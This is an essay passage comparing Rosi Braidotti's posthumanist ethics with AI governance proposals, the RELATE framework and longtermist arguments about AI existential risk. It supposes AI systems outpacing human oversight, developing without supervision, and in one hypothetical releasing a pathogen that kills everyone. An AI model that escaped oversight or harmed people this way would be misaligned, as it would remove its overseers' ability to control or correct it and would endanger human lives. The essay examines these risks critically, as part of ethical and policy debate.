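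The difference from Braidotti is clearest in a case Murray-Rust and colleagues discuss, a rule that users must give their real names. An engineer who cares about fairness checks whether the software rejects some groups more often than others. Transparency requires the company to publish the rule, and autonomy perhaps requires users to consent to it. A company could do all of this and still lock out a trans woman whose documents carry her old name. Braidotti starts with questions like what a real name is, who decides, and whether the platform needs such a rule at all, and she wants the woman to help answer them.

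But the woman also needs her account back this week. A right to an explanation and an appeal would help her sooner than a seat on a design panel, and that right comes from the principles. Braidotti needs principles too, because the accountability and inclusion she demands throughout the essay are principles as general as fairness. Her approach is also open to the usual complaint that ethics guidelines rarely come with means of enforcement, since regulation is the only one she mentions.

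### Which humans stay in control?

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

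- AI does what "we" want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

One can test Braidotti's ethics on this proposal, although the application is not hers.

Braidotti is a posthumanist, but she still wants people to decide "collectively and democratically" how to manage these technologies. She would not reject human control as a relic of human supremacy, but she would object to the first guardrail's use of "humans" and "we" as if people were a single group. A caseworker who wrongly stops a disabled man's benefit because a program flagged him is a human in control, and so is a president. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes Donald Trump's remark that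 the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham's slogan would be fully satisfied even if that president alone commanded the machines.

Burnham partly answers this by saying that elected governments serving the public must shape AI. Braidotti would still ask about the process. In the days before his speech, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he planned to call the head of OpenAI. His office's announcement mentions no similar talks with benefit claimants or with countries too poor to belong to the G20.

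Braidotti's ethics has less to offer on Burnham's main worry, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Britain's AI Security Institute believes this could happen but isn't certain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

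A citizens' assembly that included refugees, claimants and Indigenous delegates would be a fairer "we" to take charge of an AI system, but it would still need a way to check whether the system was doing what the assembly asked. Braidotti also does not say who could order a shutdown if a danger arose in an afternoon and consultation took months.

### Computational statistics and power

Braidotti describes AI as "a system of computational statistics to the nth power". This is a defensible account of training, in which a language model adjusts its internal numbers to predict text, but it poorly describes what AI does in late 2026. Burnham warned of systems that could soon build their own successors, and he said that AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Even Murray-Rust and colleagues, who are sceptical of the industry's claims, note that models coordinate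 with others and solve mathematical problems. The phrase also seems inconsistent with Braidotti's complaint that other people neglect the technology's complexity.

Most of her argument about power does not depend on the phrase. Companies own the systems, choose their purposes and keep the profits, and this matters more as the systems become more capable. A border scanner that reasons well can still serve an unjust border policy. Her suggestion that AI must repeat the dominant pattern in its data does depend on the phrase. A more capable system might detect that its data leave people out and correct for it, if its owners wanted that. The owners would then have less excuse for leaving people out, which if anything strengthens her case against them.

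Her proposals are more open to criticism. A collective of hackers could plausibly run its own statistical software, but it would probably struggle to pay for the computers that train a leading model. Open access also gives attackers, as well as marginalised groups, tools that can help them break into a welfare ministry's computers. When the ministry took services offline after the attack, people who depend on benefits were the most likely to suffer.

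She also does not account for power that no human holds. Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025), in *Humanism strikes back?*, criticise posthumanist scholars for embracing AI as a way to unsettle old ideas of the human while neglecting "technical self-development", the development of technology without human supervision. They think such development differs in kind from other material agency. If posthumanists blur the two, they may end up promoting technologies that revive the human-centred expansion they oppose.

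The criticism applies to Braidotti. She lists algorithms beside bacteria, animals and plants as nonhumans with which people are always intermingled, and she wants to reimagine AI as "an agent of radical relationality". Bacteria also develop without supervision, but they do not redesign themselves to get better at a task. She also always traces potestas to a company or a government, but taking AI away from the oligarchs would not help much if they had already lost control of it.

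### RELATE and the moral standing of machines

Other writers have taken her ethics in a direction she has not gone. Pasandi and Pasandi draw on Braidotti and two other theorists of the posthuman, Donna Haraway and N. Katherine Hayles, for a framework they call RELATE. It asks what obligations arise between people and AI systems without first settling whether the systems are conscious. It has four tiers:

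| Tier | Relation | Example | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tool use | Search engine | Ordinary product safety |
| 1 | Instrumental | Recommendation algorithm | Tell users how the system adapts to them |
| 2 | Affective | LaMDA, the chatbot that a Google engineer declared sentient in 2022 | Designers answer for the emotional effects |
| 3 | Deep bond | Replika, a companion app | Precautionary moral consideration |

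About half of Replika's users had made the chatbot their romantic partner. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the app's maker, Luka, removed the romantic and sexual features without warning. Users described grief and heartbreak, and the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%.

Pasandi and Pasandi want developers to do a "relational impact assessment" before releasing such a product, and they include a sample for a companion app. They argue that an assessment of Replika would have required Luka to tell users that the app was designed to create attachment, support them before any change to its personality, obtain their consent, and watch for dependence.

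Much of RELATE is in Braidotti's spirit: it counts the mines, water and electricity behind a chatbot as part of the chatbot's ethics, and cites her for the link. But she judges a relation by whether it increases the power to act, while RELATE's tiers measure how deep the relation is. In a survey of 1,006 student users that Pasandi and Pasandi cite, 3% said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The bond increased those thirty or so people's power to act in the most basic way, but it reduces that power for someone who stops seeing friends to talk to the app, and RELATE puts both cases at tier 3.

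The framework goes well beyond Braidotti on moral standing. Pasandi and Pasandi argue at tier 3 that wrongly denying standing to a possibly conscious entity is a worse mistake than wrongly granting it. Braidotti makes no such argument in either of her texts on AI. A reader could try to build one from her earlier work, since she counts some technological networks as part of *zoe* and endorses the equal worth of all living entities. But in *Cosmic Bells* she insists that hers is "not a flat ontology", so humans and algorithms can belong to the same web of relations and still differ in what others owe them.

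RELATE hardly depends on the claim, because warnings, consent and clinical oversight protect the user and would be just as justified if Replika felt nothing. Extending standing to machines also carries a risk. In *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation*, Carrigan worries that posthumanists are helping the legal case for treating language models as persons. He looks for an alternative in the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati's relational humanism, because a humanism based on individual capacities would have to revise its account of what sets humans apart each time machines acquired another capacity. Braidotti has her own reason to worry, because a company could try to blame its decisions on a chatbot that counted as a legal person.

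## Affirmative ethics against longtermist reasoning about existential risk

Braidotti's complaint that transhumanists aim too far ahead also applies to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is "one of the key moral priorities of our time", as the publisher of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) describes it. Strong longtermism makes the far future the chief priority. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Many of them think advanced AI poses the greatest such risk.

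### The argument and its arithmetic

Longtermists can argue from four premises:

1. Future people count as much as present people.
2. There could be vastly more of them than there are people today.
3. What people do now can change the probability of extinction.
4. People should do whatever has the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.

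If all four are true, a tiny reduction in extinction risk can be worth more than a large benefit to people alive today.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2019) defend a careful version of longtermism. They argue that in a wide class of decisions, the best option on the available evidence is the one with the best effects on the very long-run future. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper separates this claim about value from a claim about what people ought to do. A parent, for example, could agree that protecting the far future would do the most good and still think she owes more to her own children.

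The numbers come from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. At about a hundred years per life, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Now suppose someone cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is:

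10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives. Bostrom also gives a much larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, most of them lived by minds running on computers. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and says that cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His figures actually multiply to 10³⁰, so he understates the result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because hardly anything else can affect the answer once one number is this large. This may be why the method worries people.

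Bostrom qualifies his argument. He assumes for simplicity that the value of lives adds up and doesn't depend on when people live, but says these assumptions could be relaxed. His "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he calls it a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral ends. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and choices, and concerns the value of a little more effort now. A longtermist can therefore support spending more on AI safety without wanting to close hospitals to fund it.

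### What Braidotti says about the long term

Braidotti comments directly on longtermism only briefly. In her 2025 essay on AI, she writes that transhumanism is "strongly utopian by aiming at the long term", adding "long termism" in brackets, and says it neglects the "environmental deterioration" already happening on Earth. She has in mind the plan to settle the Moon and Mars, on which billionaires are spending fortunes. She names no longtermist philosopher and discusses none of the four premises.

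In the same essay she uses the phrase "existential threats" differently, for threats that come from technology companies' centralized and unchecked business model and from what other critics call "techno-feudalism", in which billionaires rule much as lords once did. She says these threats endanger "our collective futures", so she is also worried about the future.

She had criticized the institutions behind this research nearly a decade earlier. In *Posthuman Critical Theory*, Braidotti (2016) says that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, saw enhancement through brain-computer interfaces as the next necessary step in evolution. She links this to a project called "super intelligence". This description poorly fits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is mostly a warning and is sceptical about brain implants. She is kinder to Cambridge's centre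 for the study of existential risk, which she credits with a balanced assessment of technology's long-term social and environmental effects. But she thinks both are politically conservative and too friendly to venture capital.

Braidotti supports caring about people who are not yet born. She writes in the 2016 essay that the "recipient of this care is future generations", and in a 2019 interview with the Harvard Graduate School of Design she said "we owe it to the future" to act. She could accept a modest longtermism on these grounds. She would have more trouble with how Bostrom argues from concern for future people to the priority of reducing existential risk.

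### Which premises her ethics would reject

Braidotti has never answered the longtermist argument premise by premise, but her other work suggests she would reject treating a single "humanity" as the bearer of value, summing lives across unequal positions, and using fear as a guide to action.

Braidotti's clearest objection is to the idea of a single humanity. In *The Posthuman* (2013), she asks who exactly the "we" is in a "pan-humanity bonded in fear of a common threat". She draws on the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who doubts that it is fair to call climate change a common human concern when rich countries have caused so much more of it than poor ones. The same objection applies to AI risk. A company in California could cause a disaster that kills a farmer in Chad who had no say in what the company built.

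A longtermist can reply that people may share a danger without sharing the blame, and Braidotti agrees. Her objection is stronger against Bostrom's idea of humanity's purpose. Philip Højme, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, argues that Bostrom relies on a universal notion of human values. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe, comparable in seriousness to extinction, if humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", which means close to the greatest feasible control over nature. This could include a humanity that lived contentedly for a billion years after voting against enhancement and space travel. Braidotti defends the right of communities to make such choices, so she has good reason to ask who decided that these people had failed.

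Summing lives is egalitarian in one way, since a refugee counts as much as a billionaire, but a total doesn't show who harmed whom. Bostrom prints a graph of world population over the last century and observes that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust "fail to register". He calls these events horrible and argues that extinction would be worse still. The graph also illustrates the problem with totals, because a genocide can destroy a people and its language while the world's population keeps rising. In his chart of risks, Bostrom classes genocide as "crushing" in severity but local in scope, so it is not an existential risk. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, object to the assumption that genocides matter less than extinction.

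In her pandemic essay, Braidotti says that "the fear of death and extinction is an integral part of colonized cultures". Conquest brought epidemics, dispossession and the destruction of the land, and she adds that catastrophe on this scale is still everyday life for many people. For a nation that lost most of its members to smallpox and settlers, the end of the world has partly already happened. This is a strong argument against treating extinction as the only catastrophe that ends a future. It doesn't show that the number of people affected is irrelevant, and Braidotti herself appeals to numbers when she points out that those whom "Man" excludes are often the majority.

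Her case against fear, which she thinks reduces people's power to act, is weaker. The notes to her interview on Extrapolate call the "doomsday" narrative fake, though the wording is probably the host's. But longtermists do not have to be afraid. An actuary can recommend fire insurance without fearing fire, and Bostrom's argument is an expected-value calculation. He even rejects the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, because he argues that no one can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so following the rule would mean living only for the present.

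Braidotti has some support on how campaigners should talk about extinction. According to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups and think tanks, messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. People avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and can't relate the threat to their own lives. Public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This may be a reason to change the message, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

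### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics suspect that longtermist reasoning about existential risk neglects present suffering. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and the global South, quotes the charge that wealthy parties in the North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also raises the question of whose livelihood is at stake in the fear of existential risk.

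Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw the public's attention away from those harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

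Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

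One result in the second experiment did point towards distraction. The perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the fall narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it. Even people who had just read about extinction thought immediate harms were more likely.

These experiments are good evidence that members of the public can worry about more than one thing at a time. They are weaker evidence about ministries and foundations, which can't spend the same money twice. Participants also answered after seeing a handful of headlines, while Braidotti is worried about a public mood that builds up over years.

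### Crary's critique

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, has made a much fuller case against longtermism. In a March 2026 lecture published by Public Seminar, she argues that longtermists judge from an abstract "point-of-view-of-the-universe", from which they think they can compare wellbeing anywhere. They therefore miss many injustices that people can recognise only if they know the history of the institutions responsible. A welfare total can record that a family is poor, for example, but not that a bank refused the grandparents a mortgage because they were Black.

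This is close to Braidotti's politics of location, but Crary also cites John Rawls's complaint that utilitarians fail to "take seriously the distinction between persons". On this view, a gain to one person doesn't simply cancel a loss to another, because they have separate lives. Braidotti can't easily use this argument, because she regards individuals as portions of a common life and is hostile to the Kantian tradition behind Rawls. She has to base her objection to adding up gains and losses across people on unequal power instead.

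Crary also traces longtermism to the transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s and to the technology billionaires who later paid for its institutes. This history helps explain who benefits, but it doesn't refute any of the four premises. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), she says longtermism gives AI companies a moral excuse for the harm they do. That charge is too broad. She herself mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whose call to halt AI research doesn't serve those companies.

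Her doubts about the technology have become less convincing. She calls the belief that human-level AI is imminent "more religious than scientific". She also thinks it is unclear why language models would ever become agents, because agents can step back from an impulse and ask whether to follow it. But a model doesn't need that kind of reflection to help build its successor. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

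### A danger to people already alive

METR's estimate is the main evidence in a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. This means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They say companies are not on track to align such a system, which would mean making it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

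These forecasts predict what AI will be able to do and don't give a probability of extinction, but they make it hard to say that worrying about an AI catastrophe means neglecting the present. Even if they are wrong by ten years, most people now alive would live to suffer the consequences. Braidotti's charge still applies to a billionaire who would rather build a city on Mars than clean up a river.

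Concern about extinction also doesn't require longtermism. About eight billion people are alive today. A policy that cut the chance of AI killing them all by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation, without counting future people. The much smaller reduction Bostrom considers, one millionth of a percentage point, would save only 80. Counting future generations therefore matters most to the argument when the available reduction in risk is tiny.

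Bostrom recognises that there are other arguments for his conclusion. He suggests that most people alive today would favour reducing existential risk after informed democratic deliberation, even if future people had no voice in the process. Braidotti would have little reason to object to that procedure if it included those whom such discussions usually leave out.

### If AI kills everyone

Suppose an AI system releases a pathogen that kills every human being. Longtermists can explain clearly why this would be worse than almost anything else. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thinks it is between the two wars, because only the second prevents all future human history.

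Longtermism gives little guidance on who should have the power to switch the system off, or who should pay for preventing the disaster. It gives no reason to prefer taxing AI companies to taxing farmers in Chad if both policies reduce the risk equally, cost the same and have the same effect on people's wellbeing. Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so machines with worthwhile lives might count as its continuation. On his view, eight billion deaths would still be a terrible loss, but the future might not be lost if such machines survived.

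Braidotti's ethics condemns human extinction because it would destroy everyone's power to act, and she told Harvard that people should care for those who come after them. She can still sound strangely calm about extinction, since *zoe* would carry on without humans, much as the flowers came up during the lockdowns. In Davis and Braidotti's interview *The Amoderns* (2016), she complains that neo-Kantians accuse her of hating humanity, which is unfair given her concern for future people.

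Her advice to make friends with death and draw energy from it is less helpful. In the Harvard interview she adds that people should live as "transient, slightly wounded" visitors, and she mocks Silicon Valley's dreams of immortality. This is sensible advice about one's own death, which is certain and which other people will survive, but extinction from AI is avoidable and would leave nobody to draw energy from it.

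Braidotti could make a stronger argument from her idea of the virtual, meaning what people could still become. Extinction would destroy those possibilities as well as the people. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, similarly bases ethics in this area on commitment to the human future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects", including cultural traditions in all their diversity. Braidotti would doubt that everyone shares one project, but she could accept the overlapping ones. Their loss would explain why extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, without an expected-value calculation. It wouldn't explain how much worse, which someone with a limited budget needs to know.

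### A fixed budget

Suppose a government has 100 million euros left and two proposals. One would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. The other would repair a program that wrongly denies medical care to undocumented migrants, and would certainly save 10,000 of them. The result depends on who counts:

| Who counts | Expected lives saved by the safety work | Lives saved by the repair |
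|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁶ future people as well | About 10 billion | 10,000 |

The repair is narrowly the better choice if only living people count. If the safety work instead reduced the risk by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 living people in expectation and be the better choice even without counting future people. On the longtermist figures, the safety work would be the better choice even if the repair saved a billion people.

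Longtermism therefore gives a definite answer, but the minister can't use it to check whether "one in a million" is correct. Bostrom admits that no rigorous method yields precise probabilities for the more speculative scenarios. An official who made up the figure could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the calculation would still favor the safety work by a huge margin. Many people would distrust the calculation for that reason, and they would be right to want independent evidence that the safety work has any effect.

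Braidotti would start by asking who wrote the two proposals, whether any migrants took part, and why the AI companies aren't paying for the safety work. These are good questions, because governments often treat a budget as fixed when they could raise more money. Asking them might also show that the program should never have decided on medical care.

If the money really is fixed, Braidotti's ethics favours the migrants, because the harm to them is certain and the government is inflicting it. But the migrants would also die in an extinction. If harm that is certain to befall marginalized groups always came first, no money would ever go to prevention, because there is always such harm somewhere. Braidotti offers no way of deciding when a risk to everyone is large enough to come first. An assembly that included migrants could make the choice more legitimate, but its members would still need a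 way to decide this.

### When smaller harms add up

The two proposals may be less separate than they appear in the budget. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which advanced AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

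She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch everybody. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, people who don't trust any news source won't trust an official warning about a grid attack.

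Kasirzadeh argues that this view can reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about present injustice. It suits Braidotti's argument because it explains how concentrated technological power could be the "existential threat" she claims it is. Longtermists also have reason to take this threat seriously, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers futures that are permanently and dismally flawed. A techno-feudal order that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore qualify even if nobody died.

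The accumulative view gives the minister another reason to repair the medical program, since a state that wrongly denies people care loses some of the trust it will need in an emergency. But the 2040 scenario shows only that such a collapse is conceivable, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely it is. Repairing the program also wouldn't stop an AI system from releasing a pathogen next year. And not every injustice weakens the society that commits it. A state can mistreat a small minority for centuries without collapsing, and for Braidotti the mistreatment would be just as wrong if it never endangered anyone else.
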